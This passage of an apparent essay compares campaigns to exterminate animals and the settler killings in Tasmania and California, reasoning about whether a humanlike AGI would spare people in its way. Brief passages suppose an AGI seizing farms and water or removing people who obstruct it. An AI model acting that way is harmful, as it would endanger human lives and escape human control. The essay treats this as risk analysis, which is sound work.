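People killed the sharks for different reasons. A fisherman who shot a tangled shark to save the rest of his net was removing an obstacle and would have been happier if the shark had never come, whereas a visitor who came to harpoon one would have been disappointed to find none. The Canadian Pacific Railway advertised this sport, and boys in Bamfield rammed sharks with small boats for fun. Newspapers treated such sport as part of a "War on Sharks" and called the shark a "salmon-killing monster", though it eats plankton. The killings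 recorded in the annual reports look more like indifferent harm, because the reports list damaged nets and dead sharks in the same flat tone.

Pete Fletcher, an 18-year-old deckhand on another patrol boat, had enjoyed seeing the sharks as a child, and he hated ramming them. He eventually quit, but the department could carry on without him, so his compassion saved few sharks, if any.

Basking sharks could not breed fast enough to replace the ones people killed. COSEWIC puts their rate of increase at 2.3 percent a year, so a population of 750 would add about 17 sharks a year. People were killing at least 40 a year, which would have wiped out 750 sharks in about 25 years. The 750 is COSEWIC's estimate of the smallest population that could have lasted that long, not a count.

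By the mid-2000s, COSEWIC knew of only six confirmed sightings of the sharks in Canada's Pacific waters since 1996, and four of those had been caught by trawlers. The campaign can't fully explain the decline, because a group in Clayoquot Sound, farther up the coast, outlasted it by more than twenty years and disappeared only in the early 1990s, as salmon farms were spreading through the area.

### The coyote

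People killed far more coyotes than thylacines or basking sharks. The historian Andrew Gulliford writes in an opinion column for High Country News that the federal hunters who went after the last wolves killed 20,241 coyotes in their first three years. In 1931 the Biological Survey had $404,062 to spend on poison. Pitchstone Waters' essay *Stop Killing Coyotes* reports that the survey's successor collected 3.6 million carcasses between 1945 and 1972. Many in the agency believed that poison had killed another three million whose bodies nobody found, but that number is a guess, and the agency had a reason to guess high.

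Meanwhile the coyote was spreading. Hody and Kays (2018), in *Mapping the expansion of coyotes (Canis latrans) across North and Central America*, used museum specimens, excavated bones and wildlife agencies' records to map where coyotes lived in each decade from 1900. For thousands of years coyotes had lived mainly in open country in the western two-thirds of North America. They now live from the Atlantic to the Pacific and from Alaska to Panama, and their range has grown by about 40 percent since the 1950s. Farmers helped them spread by clearing forests. The extermination of wolves and cougars, which had preyed on coyotes and competed with them, probably helped too, so the Biological Survey's success against wolves likely made coyotes harder to get rid of.

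Coyote populations can survive heavy killing. Some females breed before they are a year old, and a researcher in Texas found larger litters where coyotes were scarcer. Knowlton and Gese, in *Coyote Population Processes Revisited*, argue that food supply mainly determines how many coyotes there are, because dominant animals hold territories and limit which others can settle and breed. When a hunter kills a breeding coyote, another can therefore take its place. *Population Dynamics of Eastern Coyotes in Southeastern Ontario* (2022), a thesis on a hunted population, reports that other coyotes quickly replaced the breeders that died, and concludes that indiscriminate killing is unlikely to reduce coyote numbers.

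Heavy trapping can reduce the number of pups a coyote population produces, according to research described in *Why are coyote populations difficult to control?* (2017). Pregnancy rates and litter sizes rose somewhat after trapping, but the population had fewer adults and more juveniles, which rarely breed. Many of the juveniles had come from elsewhere to look for territories. These findings suggest that the common claim that killing coyotes produces more of them, because the survivors have so many pups, is mostly wrong.

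If immigration refills empty territories, coyotes survived because the killing was patchy. Ranchers and federal hunters cleared them from places with sheep, and others moved in from places without sheep. A campaign across the whole range at once might have wiped them out, but it would have cost far more and protected few extra sheep.

The campaign also lost support before anyone knew whether it would succeed. According to *Relative Vulnerability of Coyotes to Removal Methods*, public attitudes changed and sheep farming shrank into smaller, more scattered areas, which made extermination an unrealistic goal. Since the early 1970s, hunters have concentrated on places where coyotes attack sheep.

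### What predicted extinction

A population shrinks when deaths from killing and all other causes outnumber births and newcomers, so the number killed isn't enough to show whether a population will shrink. In 1963, fisheries officers in Barkley Sound killed 37 basking sharks and 34 sea lions, which were on the same list of pests. Only the sharks disappeared. They bred very slowly and were also dying in nets by the hundred.

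A small, closed range makes extermination easier. When the thylacine disappeared from Tasmania, it was long extinct on the Australian mainland, so no newcomers could replace the dead. *Limited Genetic Diversity Preceded Extinction of the Tasmanian Tiger* reports that it also had little genetic variety left. But the Tasmanian devil lived on the same island, caught the same disease and survived. A large range doesn't guarantee safety either, since wolves once lived across most of the United States and no longer do. A large range helps only if hunters leave enough of it alone for the animals to spread back.

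Breeding rate explains well what happened to the shark and the coyote, but not what happened to rats. Rats breed faster than coyotes, yet conservationists have cleared them from Campbell Island and several others. On an island, a single campaign can reach every rat, and no more arrive unless a boat brings them. Alberta has managed something similar on the mainland, where most of the rats that turn up arrive by truck or train.

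The thylacine's case is less clear. Prowse and colleagues estimated that its population could grow by up to about 40 percent a year in good conditions, far faster than the shark's. But Paddle describes it as a slow breeder that had up to four young every second year. If he is right, the estimate may be too high, and hunting alone would have been more dangerous to it than the simulations suggest.

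As a species becomes scarce, the last few animals get harder to find, which should eventually make hunters give up. In Tasmania hunters may have given up on the thylacine, but it died out anyway. Barry Brook and colleagues analysed 1,237 reported observations of thylacines from 1910 onwards, according to the University of Tasmania's *New study reveals that the Tasmanian tiger might have survived to 1980s*. They concluded that the species probably died out between the 1940s and the 1970s, and that its last refuge was probably in the remote southwest. The dates are uncertain because they depend on how much one trusts sightings made after the last capture. If they are even roughly right, the bounty hunters never found the last thylacines. A very small population can die out without being hunted, because its animals may fail to find mates, or inbreed, or all die in a run of bad years.

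The cost of hunting did little to limit the killing of basking sharks. The *Comox Post* was already out on patrol, so killing each extra shark required little more than a detour. The killing could therefore continue after the sharks had become too rare to do much damage.

Governments paid for all or part of the killing in every campaign in the table, including the ones that failed, so public money cannot have determined which ones succeeded. Governments probably spent more on killing coyotes than on any other animal in the table, yet the coyote is the most successful survivor. Money could still matter locally. The Van Diemen's Land Company had been paying 10 shillings for a thylacine. When the government set its bounty at a pound for an adult, the company matched it and the government reimbursed the company.

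It also seems plausible that an animal is safer if somebody gains from its survival. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service documented 20 places in the Southeast where people released coyotes to hunt them with hounds, according to *Morphological and Genetic Assessments of Coyote Diet in Qualla Boundary, North Carolina*. But Hody and Kays report that coyotes brought in ahead of the natural spread usually failed to establish themselves, so these hunters probably did little to help the species.

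Nobody who gained from living basking sharks or thylacines could protect them. The railway and the harpooners needed live sharks in the sea, but none of them owned the sharks or could stop others from killing them. Museums mostly wanted dead thylacines. One museum director offered trappers 17 shillings and sixpence for a body with a good skin, on top of the government's one-pound bounty.

The best predictor of whether a species survived is therefore whether people could kill animals faster than the population recovered, everywhere it lived and for long enough. Human kindness explains little of the difference between the coyote and the thylacine, so the survivors are weak evidence that a stronger agent with human instincts would spare whatever was in its way. People facing such an agent would have some of the coyote's advantages, since they live almost everywhere and adapt to new places. But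 they breed slowly, and they need farms and clean water, which an AGI could take or ruin without hunting anyone. Sheep probably reduced the thylacine's food in a similar way before the bounty began.

### The pests that few people remember

Ten cases are too few to give reliable odds, and they are not a fair sample. Historians write more about extinctions and spectacular mistakes, such as China's campaign against sparrows, than about pests that farmers put up with for centuries. Nobody has a list of all the animals that people have considered pests, so the share that people exterminated is unknown.

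Even official killing can leave little record if the animal survives. The National Research Council's *Wolves, Bears, and Their Prey in Alaska* (1997) gives estimates of how many wolves hunters killed in Alaska in each period from around 1900 to 1959, but it covers the bounties on bald eagles and Dolly Varden char, a relative of the trout, in one sentence with no dates or totals. Australian Geographic's *Iconic Australian animals that once had a bounty on them* calls the thylacine by far the most famous case of a bounty leading to extinction. It also covers the wombat, which Victoria paid people to kill until 1966 and still classed as vermin in some areas until 1984. The common wombat is doing well, though one of its relatives, the northern hairy-nosed wombat, is critically endangered.

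Some people controlled predators for generations without exterminating them. The National Research Council describes the Athabascan peoples of interior Alaska, who taught in their stories that hunters always needed to keep wolves, bears, eagles and sea otters "down". They killed bears and eagles whenever they could, and regularly killed wolf cubs in their hunting areas, where they knew nearly all the dens. Wolves and bears were still common enough to supply a fur market when outsiders arrived in the nineteenth century. The stories don't show whether the Athabascans only wanted fewer predators or would have removed them all if they had had strychnine, and nobody can measure how far the killing reduced the animals' numbers.

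The selection also works in the other direction, because some local extinctions must have gone unrecorded, particularly among small animals that nobody was counting. Governments kept accounts of the bounties they paid, but farmers had no reason to record what they poisoned on their own land. The only records of the sport killing of basking sharks are newspaper stories, so COSEWIC's estimate of the number killed ranges from 50 to 400.

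Tolerance is even harder to find in the records. For years, British Columbia's provincial officials treated sharks as a nuisance to be put up with, and their refusal to pay a bounty would probably be forgotten if the federal government hadn't later started killing the sharks. A basking shark that people called Old Joe regularly visited Bamfield. Staff at the local cable station used him for target practice, and his fin was full of bullet holes, but the fishing community had come to accept him. Then a ferry captain new to the route rammed him, apparently thinking he was doing the village a favor.

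## Settlers and states that killed people who stood in their way

The Van Diemen's Land Company, which employed the tigerman at Woolnorth, also fought people over its sheep. In 1827 its shepherds in northwestern Tasmania killed an Aboriginal man and abducted Aboriginal women. In revenge, Aboriginal people speared a shepherd and killed more than 100 sheep. Colonists then attacked a camp at dawn and killed 12 people. In February 1828, four company workers ambushed a group collecting shellfish below a cliff at Cape Grim and probably killed about 30 of them. Company employees said they believed killing Aboriginal people to protect livestock was justified.

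The shepherds knew their victims were human and killed them anyway, but that knowledge may still have limited the killing in ways that nothing limited the killing of wolves. Tasmania in the 1820s and California after 1846 are good places to check this, because historians have tried to count the dead in both. They are also among the worst cases, so they can't show how often settlers exterminate the people they find.

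### Labor and land

Colonists who live off other people's labor need those people alive, but settlers who want the land for themselves do not. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe 2006) is the best-known statement of this contrast. Patrick Wolfe, a historian who worked in Australia, wrote elsewhere that settler colonies are "premised on displacing indigenes from (or replacing them on) the land". He called this the logic of elimination, in which settlers break up the native society and build their own on its land.

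Deer kept for venison and wolves near a flock differ in the same way. But Wolfe used "elimination" to mean more than killing. Settlers could also drive people off, confine them, or absorb them until they no longer counted as a separate people with a claim to the land. He thought elimination had sometimes become genocide, but that the two were not the same. He also called invasion "a structure not an event", because he thought the pressure on native societies continued long after the fighting ended.

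Several critics object that settlers often wanted both land and labor. Englert (2020) argues in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* that settler colonies both exploited and eliminated native people, and sometimes moved from one to the other. In Verso's *Forum on Patrick Wolfe*, Robin Kelley makes a similar point about Africa, where Europeans wanted the land as well as the labor. Developing Economics' *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020) adds that treating settler colonies as a separate class hides their part in the growth of the world economy.

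Being useful did not always protect people from settlers who wanted their land, though it might sometimes do so if the critics are right. Society for Cultural Anthropology's *On Exterminability* discusses killings at Napalpí, in Argentina. In 2023 a descendant of the survivors asked, "Why would they want to kill the very people who worked for them?" One possible answer is that workers are worth sparing only if they are hard to replace. The essay connects the question with Wolfe's claim that the drive to eliminate usually outweighs the drive to exploit.

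Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, collects further objections from historians and Indigenous scholars. They argue that Wolfe and his followers tend to mistake what settlers intended for what happened, and so neglect what Indigenous people did to prevent it. They also object that these scholars define settler colonies by success, concentrating on countries where settlers became the majority and gained independence, and giving little weight to Algeria or Angola, where large settler populations failed to do so. Lists of exterminated pests are similarly biased toward successful campaigns.

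Schayegh also notes that Canada and New Zealand saw less open warfare than Australia and the United States, although settlers took land in all four. So Wolfe's theory explains fairly well why settlers regarded people as obstacles, but not when settlers would try to kill them all. The historians Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker prefer to call settler colonialism a process, which leaves more room for turning points like those in Tasmania.

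### Tasmania's Black War

Between 3,000 and 7,000 Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. For two decades there was only scattered violence. Between 1815 and 1830 the number of colonists rose from about 2,000 to 24,000, and the number of sheep rose from 38,000 in 1814 to 680,000 in 1830. The flocks spread over land where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroos for food, and the kangaroos became scarce.

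Livestock was not the only cause of the war, and may not have been the main one. White men outnumbered white women by six to one, and some abducted or raped Aboriginal women and children. These attacks were probably the main immediate trigger, according to Green Left's *Tasmania's Black War*. According to The Conversation's *Noted works*, a review by the historian Lyndall Ryan of Nicholas Clements's book on the war, Aboriginal men surrounded the culprits' hut and clubbed them to death, and stockmen from the district avenged them by attacking an Aboriginal camp at night. Clements thinks these vigilante parties almost certainly killed more people than the official ones.

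At first the Aboriginal fighters mostly took revenge for killings and abductions, but they also burned crops and huts and told colonists to leave. They learned that a musket took about 30 seconds to reload, so they drew the colonists' fire and then closed in. As the war went on, they increasingly raided huts because they were hungry. Green Left counts 20 attacks in 1824 and 259 in 1830, and says that war parties speared thousands of sheep and cattle.

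The governor, George Arthur, had promised Aboriginal people the protection of British law when he arrived in 1824. Four years later he declared martial law against them in the settled districts. He told his men to use force only if they could not otherwise make people leave, to treat humanely anyone who surrendered, and always to spare women and children. But the patrols' main tactic was to raid camps at dawn, and they usually killed people in these raids. Only soldiers were allowed to shoot Aboriginal people on sight, but other colonists did so too. During the whole war, the courts prosecuted only one colonist for killing an Aboriginal person.

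In February 1830 Arthur offered £5 for each Aboriginal adult captured and £2 for each child. That October, in an operation called the Black Line, he sent about 2,200 men, roughly three-quarters of them convicts and civilians, to sweep the settled districts in a front more than 300 kilometers long. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* describes the aim as intimidating, capturing, displacing and relocating people. Arthur wanted to drive four Aboriginal nations onto a planned reserve on the Tasman Peninsula. The line broke up in rough country, and most of the people it was supposed to catch slipped through. In seven weeks the men captured two people and killed two.

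Negotiation worked better. George Augustus Robinson, a missionary whom Arthur employed, traveled across the island with Aboriginal negotiators. On December 31, 1831, they met 26 survivors of the Oyster Bay and Big River nations, led by Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta. Woolaytopinnyer, the wife of another resistance leader, persuaded them to surrender. Soon afterward the government shipped them to Flinders Island, north of Tasmania, and over the next few years removed almost all the remaining Aboriginal people.

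Historians disagree about how many Aboriginal people the colonists killed. So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* gives the reported deaths in eastern Tasmania between 1824 and 1831 as 219 colonists and 260 Aboriginal people. The Aboriginal figure is certainly too low, because most killings of Aboriginal people went unreported. Clements starts from about 1,000 Aboriginal people in the east before the war and 100 after it, which leaves 900 dead. He guesses that colonists killed 600 of them, with a possible range of 400 to 1,000, and that the rest died of disease, in fights with other Aboriginal groups or from natural causes. Ryan calculates that 838 were killed, based on a newspaper's estimate of 1,200 Aboriginal people in the settled districts in 1826. Other historians would add at least 400 deaths in the northwest.

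These estimates depend on a starting population that nobody counted, but even Clements's lowest figure is two-fifths of the people he thinks lived in the east. Some historians call this genocide, while others argue that the colonial government did not intend to destroy the Aboriginal population. The first group could be right about the stockmen who raided camps and the second about the government, since the stockmen were not carrying out Arthur's instructions.

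### California from 1846 to 1873

American forces invaded California in 1846, and the gold rush soon brought many settlers. Benjamin Madley, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports in *An American Genocide* that the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 by 1873. According to the North Coast Journal, he used army records, newspapers and other sources to reconstruct hundreds of incidents in which vigilantes, soldiers and militiamen killed or harmed Native people.

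Madley estimates that they killed between 9,492 and 16,094 people, and told Newsweek that he had used conservative figures. The researcher Sherburne Cook had earlier estimated about 4,300, and one recent historian estimates no more than 2,000. The estimates probably differ partly because the researchers place different amounts of trust in reports from the killers' side, whose writers could hide a massacre or exaggerate a victory. Even Madley's figures equal only about 8 to 13 percent of the fall in population. Disease, hunger and forced labor caused much of the rest, and settlers contributed to those deaths too by driving people away from their sources of food.

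The state government played a large part in the killing. In Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, Madley says that governors called out or authorized at least 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, and that legislators raised up to $1.51 million to fund them. The militiamen killed at least 1,342 people. Two governors openly threatened annihilation. The militia was responsible for only a small share of the deaths, but Madley argues that the expeditions encouraged vigilantes by showing that the state would reward killers instead of punishing them.

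The Yuki lived in Round Valley, in northern California. Between 1856 and 1859, settlers and private militias killed more than 1,000 of them, with state money and cooperation. The settlers wanted the valley, and some also wanted bounties on Native people or captives to sell or keep as servants. About 300 Yuki survived. The killing stopped when the U.S. Army stationed soldiers there, although Madley blames the army for massacres elsewhere that set an example for the militias. The Yuki are now one of the peoples of the Round Valley Indian Tribes.

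Across the state, settlers forced between 10,000 and 27,000 Native Californians to work for them, including 4,000 to 7,000 children. This fits Englert's objection better than Wolfe's contrast, because settlers killed people for their land and enslaved others in the same years. The demand for labor kept some people alive, but it also gave settlers a reason to attack villages that were not in anyone's way.

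### How far the animal campaigns were similar

Livestock helped set off the killing in both places, as it did with wolves. In northern California, four ranchers tracked a band of Yana people to a cave and killed about 30 of them. A chronicle quoted by Newsweek mentions meat in the cave, which suggests the ranchers were looking for people who had taken their cattle. Settlers had also destroyed much of the food the raiders once relied on, as happened to wolves on the plains.

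Unlike a wolf that killed a calf for food, a war party that speared a hundred sheep and left them was sending a message. Colonists had also given Aboriginal people cause for revenge. Clements argues that by 1828 most settler violence came from fear of attack and a growing belief that only extermination would bring peace. Ranchers had little reason to fear that wolves would kill them. On this account, much of the settlers' killing was closer to hostile harm than to the indifferent harm in Bailey's manual on wolves.

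Colonists sometimes described people as animals. In 1826 the *Colonial Times*, a Tasmanian newspaper, warned that Aboriginal people would be "hunted down like wild beasts, and destroyed" unless the government moved them to an island. The newspaper made this comparison to argue for removal, so the comparison is poor evidence that the writer thought of them as animals. Old newspapers also can't show whether such language made killing easier, which psychologists have tried to test in experiments on dehumanization. When Arthur declared martial law, he called Aboriginal people "open enemies of the King". Governments also call other people enemies, and they allow enemies to surrender.

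Governments paid by the head for people as well as for animals. Arthur's rewards, like the later thylacine bounty, were lower for the young, but he paid for living captives. In August 1830 he added that he would not pay for the capture of friendly people and would prosecute anyone who killed them. The reward probably still led to deaths, because men who surprised a camp at night were more likely to shoot than to take prisoners. Some Round Valley settlers seem to have hunted Native people for bounties, much as wolfers hunted wolves.

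California's militia expeditions were more like the federal wolf hunts, since the public paid and ranchers got much of the benefit. Settlers probably wouldn't have spent $1,100 of their own money to kill one person who might take a cow. The subsidy therefore probably mattered more for killing people than for killing wolves when wolves were common, because people could fight back and cost more to hunt.

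Some colonists were also willing to use the same methods on people. An official committee in Tasmania received proposals to leave poisoned flour and sugar in decoy huts and to track people with bloodhounds. Its report in March 1830 recommended mounted police and supported the rewards for capture, whereas official policy for wolves was to use poison.

The records also differ. Paddle could count thylacine bounties because hunters had to report an animal to be paid for it. Colonists who killed Aboriginal people had a reason to keep quiet, even though they were very unlikely to end up in court, which suggests they expected some disapproval. Californians seem to have been less discreet, since Madley was able to take so much from newspapers.

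### What people could do that wolves could not

Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists and burned many farms. By Clements's estimate, fewer than three Aboriginal people died in the war for each colonist killed, compared with an average of about ten across Australia. Aboriginal resistance made the colony more willing to bargain. After the Black Line, colonists believed that at least 500 hostile people remained in the settled districts, though there were probably about 100. But the attacks also strengthened the demand for extermination. After a raid in 1831, the *Launceston Advertiser* declared that only "utter annihilation" would subdue them.

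People could also make agreements and alliances. In New Zealand, the British Crown and Māori leaders signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and New Zealand had less of this violence than Australia did. That may have been because Māori were strong enough to get a treaty, rather than because the treaty restrained settlers. In Tasmania, Arthur first tried to explain his intentions with pictures. The National Museum of Australia's *Black Line* says the government distributed about 100 painted boards, many nailed to trees in the bush. They showed the British hanging both white men who killed black men and black men who killed white men, which the courts did not do. Some Aboriginal people guided the patrols, and others went with Robinson to persuade the rest that they would die if they stayed. Woolaytopinnyer ended the war through a conversation, after 2,200 men had failed to end it.

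Some officials and religious reformers objected to the killing. Arthur admitted that the British had been "the first aggressors". George Murray, the British minister for the colonies, warned him that any attempt to make Aboriginal people extinct would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government. Schayegh notes that abolitionists and evangelical Christians called for a more humane colonization, particularly in the 1830s and 1840s. By then most of eastern Tasmania's Aboriginal people were dead. In 1862, more than a decade into the killing in California, legislators there repealed the law that allowed settlers to kidnap and enslave Native people.

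### Two readings of the same history

On one reading, being human gave people very little protection once settlers wanted their land. Both places had laws against murder, but almost nobody enforced them for Native victims. In the cave in California, one of the ranchers "could not bear" to shoot children with his heavy rifle because of what it did to their bodies, so he shot them with a revolver instead. The story comes from a chronicle published later, so the details are uncertain. If it is true, the rancher's compassion affected only his choice of weapon.

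On the other reading, killing people met resistance that killing wolves did not, and it usually stopped sooner. In 1828 Arthur proposed to set aside land for Aboriginal people and supply them with food, provided they stayed within its borders. Nobody in power proposed this for thylacines, although some Tasmanians opposed the bounty on them. Arthur's government later fed and housed the Aboriginal survivors on Flinders Island for years, though shooting them would have cost less.

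The second reading is right that officials distinguished between removing people and killing them, but it is weaker as evidence that this distinction saved many lives. Arthur's government made its most successful offer when only a few dozen fighters were left in the east, so the settlers gave up hardly any land by sparing them. Many of the people removed also died. About 220 people lived at Wybalenna, the settlement on Flinders Island, in 1833. By 1847 only 46 were left, partly because of respiratory disease. In some of the places where Robinson held captives before the voyage, three-quarters died.

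The people who tried to restrain the killing also had no stake in the land. Murray was in London and owned no sheep in Tasmania, and the soldiers in Round Valley had not come to farm it. Settlers with the same instincts, but with land at stake, were much less likely to object. If that is why outsiders behaved better, a humanlike AGI might recognize people as people and still remove them unless someone stronger, with nothing to gain, stopped it. Outside restraint was not reliable either, since martial law in Tasmania continued until January 1832 despite Murray's warning.

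Neither government exterminated the people it fought. Truganini, a Nuenonne woman who had traveled with Robinson's mission, died in 1876, and for a long time writers wrongly called her the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. Other Aboriginal women had been living with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, beyond the Black Line, and had families there.

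## Studies of whether the killing paid

Ranchers, fishermen and the shepherds of the Van Diemen's Land Company all said they killed to prevent losses. Where the victims were animals, researchers can partly check whether the killing did prevent losses. If it didn't, ignorance explains some of the exterminations, and better-informed people might have spared the animals, whereas more knowledge would not have helped the animals much if the killing worked.

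### How much livestock wolves kill

Bailey guessed in 1907 that a wolf killed about a hundred cattle a year. Better figures exist for the wolves that returned to the northern Rocky Mountains late in the twentieth century. *Modeling the relationship between wolf control and cattle depredation* (Kompaniyets and Evans, 2017) uses counts from federal wolf reports. In 1995 wolves killed three cattle and no sheep in Montana, Wyoming and Idaho. In 2012 the three states had about 1,585 wolves, which killed 184 cattle and 461 sheep, or about four animals for every ten wolves.

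These are only the confirmed kills, so the true losses are higher, because ranchers never find some of the carcasses. The count also leaves out livestock that wolves chase without killing. But for Bailey's figure to be right about modern wolves, ranchers would have to miss more than 99 of every 100 animals killed. Some of the difference is probably real, because government agents now kill many of the wolves that attack livestock, and Bailey's wolves lived on ranges where hunters had destroyed the buffalo, but he probably still guessed much too high.

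Wolves killed 67 of Montana's approximately 2.5 million cattle in 2012. About 18 percent of the cattle were in the western part of the state, where the wolves lived, so wolves killed roughly one in every 6,700 there. The losses are uneven, since many wolves live where no cattle graze. *Elusive effects of legalized wolf hunting on human-wolf interactions* (Merz, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that wolves in four northwestern states killed an average of three cattle and sheep per county each year, but about seven in a county at the 90th percentile. Within a county, one or two ranches may suffer most of the damage. A loss that hardly matters to a state's cattle industry can be serious for a ranching family, which then has the strongest reason to demand that somebody kill the wolves.

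### Three analyses of the same wolves

It is hard to tell whether killing wolves reduces these losses. Government agents kill wolves where wolves have killed livestock, so the places with the most dead wolves tend to have the most dead cattle, even if the killing works. A growing wolf population also increases both the number of wolves killed and the number of cattle lost.

Wielgus and Peebles (2014), in *Effects of Wolf Mortality on Livestock Depredations*, tried to avoid the first problem by comparing wolves killed in one year with livestock lost in the next. Their records from Montana, Wyoming and Idaho for 1987 to 2012 gave them 59 pairs of years. For each additional wolf killed, expected losses the next year rose by 5 to 6 percent for cattle and 4 percent for sheep. Losses fell only when people killed more than about a quarter of the wolves in a year. Wielgus and Peebles suggested that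 killing some members of a pack breaks it up, and that the survivors form more breeding pairs, which kill more livestock.

Their equation for cattle fits this story badly. By this equation, killing one more wolf in a state with no breeding pairs raises the next year's cattle losses by about 5 percent. That effect shrinks by about 0.13 percentage points for each breeding pair in the state, so with more than about 38 pairs, killing a wolf reduces losses. The 5 percent figure therefore can't describe the effect of killing wolves in general.

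Poudyal, Baral and Asah (2016), in *Wolf Lethal Control and Livestock Depredations*, found a more basic problem. The numbers of wolves, wolves killed and cattle lost had all risen over the period, and any numbers that rise together will look related. When they added a time trend and the previous year's losses to the analysis, the result reversed. Killing one more wolf was associated with losing 1.9 percent fewer cattle and 3.4 percent fewer sheep the following year, but 2.2 percent more sheep in the same year. Disturbed packs may attack more sheep for a while, or agents may simply kill more wolves in years when more sheep are lost.

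Kompaniyets and Evans analyzed the data a third time and criticized both earlier analyses, partly for ignoring differences among the three states. They again found that cattle losses and wolf killing rose together, but attributed this to growth in the wolf population. More wolves killed more cattle, and agents responded by killing more wolves. On their account, killing wolves begins to reduce or stabilize losses only when the population has nearly stopped growing. This is the most plausible explanation of the three, but their model did not include the number of wolves, so they inferred the cause instead of testing it.

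Statewide totals probably can't settle the question, because they combine packs that attack cattle with packs that never meet any. Poudyal and colleagues cite research on individual packs in the same region, which found that killing part of a pack reduced attacks on livestock over the next five years by 29 percent compared with leaving the pack alone, and killing all of it reduced them by 79 percent.

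### Fourteen wolves for one cow or sheep

Merz and colleagues had more detailed data, covering counties in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington from 2005 to 2021. Idaho and Montana legalized wolf hunting during this period, while Oregon and Washington did not, except on some tribal land. The researchers compared the change in a county's losses when people hunted wolves there with the change over the same years in counties without hunting. They allowed for drought, the numbers of cattle and of elk killed by hunters, and several facts about the human population.

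A county's livestock losses fell by about 2.3 percent (plausible range 0.6 to 4.1 percent) for each additional wolf that hunters killed. The average county lost three animals a year, so each wolf killed saved about 0.07 of an animal. Montana Public Radio's *Study questions effectiveness of wolf hunting for livestock loss prevention* (2025) reported this as 14 wolves killed for each cow saved, though the calculation counts sheep as well as cattle. In the counties with heavier losses, hunters would have to kill about six wolves to save one animal.

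By the same estimate, killing ten more wolves would reduce a county's losses by 21 percent, and killing fifty more would reduce them by 70 percent. But hunting did not reduce the number of wolves that government agents had to kill, either in the same year or the next.

Even the small benefit is uncertain. Most of the results lost statistical significance when the researchers used only the years from 2012, when wolf numbers in Idaho and Montana were fairly stable. *Hunting wolves reduces livestock deaths measurably, but minimally, according to new study* (Davenport 2025), the university's press release, says the reduction was not "particularly consistent, widespread or strong". But Merz and colleagues had no reliable count of wolves for each county. If counties with more wolves had both more hunting and more losses, hunting would look less effective than it is. In one of their simulations,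 correcting for this raised the estimated effect to about one animal saved for every nine wolves killed.

Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment in which they chose farms at random, killed the predators near half of them and compared the losses. *Predator control should not be a shot in the dark* (Treves, Krofel and McManus, 2016) reviewed the evidence on protecting livestock in North America and Europe. According to a news item reposted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the review covered more than 100 studies and found no test of killing predators that had successfully used this design. It also concluded that non-lethal methods had generally worked better and had been tested to higher standards of evidence.

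Treves argues that governments should suspend programs that lack rigorous evidence that they work. The lack of experiments doesn't show that killing fails, though. His advice puts the burden of proof on ranchers who want wolves killed, while someone who cared only about livestock might put it on those who want them spared.

Killing can also help one farm without helping the district. Santiago Avila (2018), who studied wolf trapping in Michigan, suggests that trapping may benefit a small minority of farmers while the attacks move to their neighbors. The neighbors might then ask for more trapping, because they would see a growing wolf problem without realizing it had spread from the first farm. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why people believe in a method that does little for farmers as a group.

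These studies measure the effect of killing some wolves while others survive and breed, and they mostly find that this saves little. None of them tests extermination, which the Biological Survey pursued in the West and which would end wolf attacks on livestock. So the weak results for ordinary hunting don't show that ranchers were wrong to want extermination. They may help explain why ranchers wanted it, since killing a few wolves at a time would have disappointed them.

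Whether extermination was worth the money depends on who paid. Merz and colleagues cite an estimate that killing a wolf in Idaho recently cost the government $9,617 on average. Few ranchers would pay that to save a sheep or two, but a rancher who pays only a small share of it through taxes may still save money.

### China's campaign against sparrows

People in China nearly exterminated the sparrows that were protecting their crops. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened and estimates the damage.

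In 1955 the Chinese government was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture. Farmers had told Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, that sparrows ate their grain. He put sparrows on a list of four pests that the country was to eliminate within seven years, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes, which he included because they spread disease.

The farmers were right that sparrows ate grain, especially in winter. But in spring and summer, sparrows eat many insects, which can make up 70 to 80 percent of what they feed their young. Some of these insects, including locusts and planthoppers, damage crops. Killing a sparrow therefore saved the grain it would have eaten but spared insects that could damage the crop.

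Chinese biologists pointed this out before the killing began. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the story of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import sparrows to replace them. Zhu also described cities in the United States and Australia that had brought in sparrows to control pests. He asked for more research into whether sparrows did more harm than good, but Mao went ahead with the killing.

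The campaign began with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform the economy rapidly. He pressed for killing sparrows at several meetings in the spring of 1958. Local governments organized millions of state employees and volunteers, who tore down nests, broke eggs and killed chicks. They shot adult birds with slingshots or banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until the birds dropped from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge at the Polish embassy in Beijing. The embassy staff refused to let the hunters in, so people surrounded the building and drummed for two days. The staff then had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

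People in China killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959, by one estimate, and the species almost disappeared there. A campaign poem called sparrows "Criminals for thousands of years" and said, "Today is payment day". The poem is as hostile as anything Americans wrote about the Custer Wolf, but the campaign had a practical purpose, and sparrows were also the easiest of the four pests to kill.

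In 1959 insects spread through the countryside and stripped the leaves from trees in several cities. Scientists protested again. In November Zhang Jinfu, the Communist Party secretary at the Academy, sent Mao a report on what sparrows ate and what foreign researchers had found. In March 1960 Mao decided to stop the killing and put bedbugs on the list of pests in place of sparrows. China then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, but Frank and colleagues could not find formal confirmation of the purchase.

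### How much the sparrows were worth

An estimated 16.5 million to 45 million people died in China's Great Famine between 1959 and 1961. Historians had long suspected that the loss of the sparrows contributed to it, but in the same years, among other failures, the government forced farmers into large communes and took too much of their grain. A fall in harvests after 1958 is therefore not enough evidence to blame the sparrow campaign.

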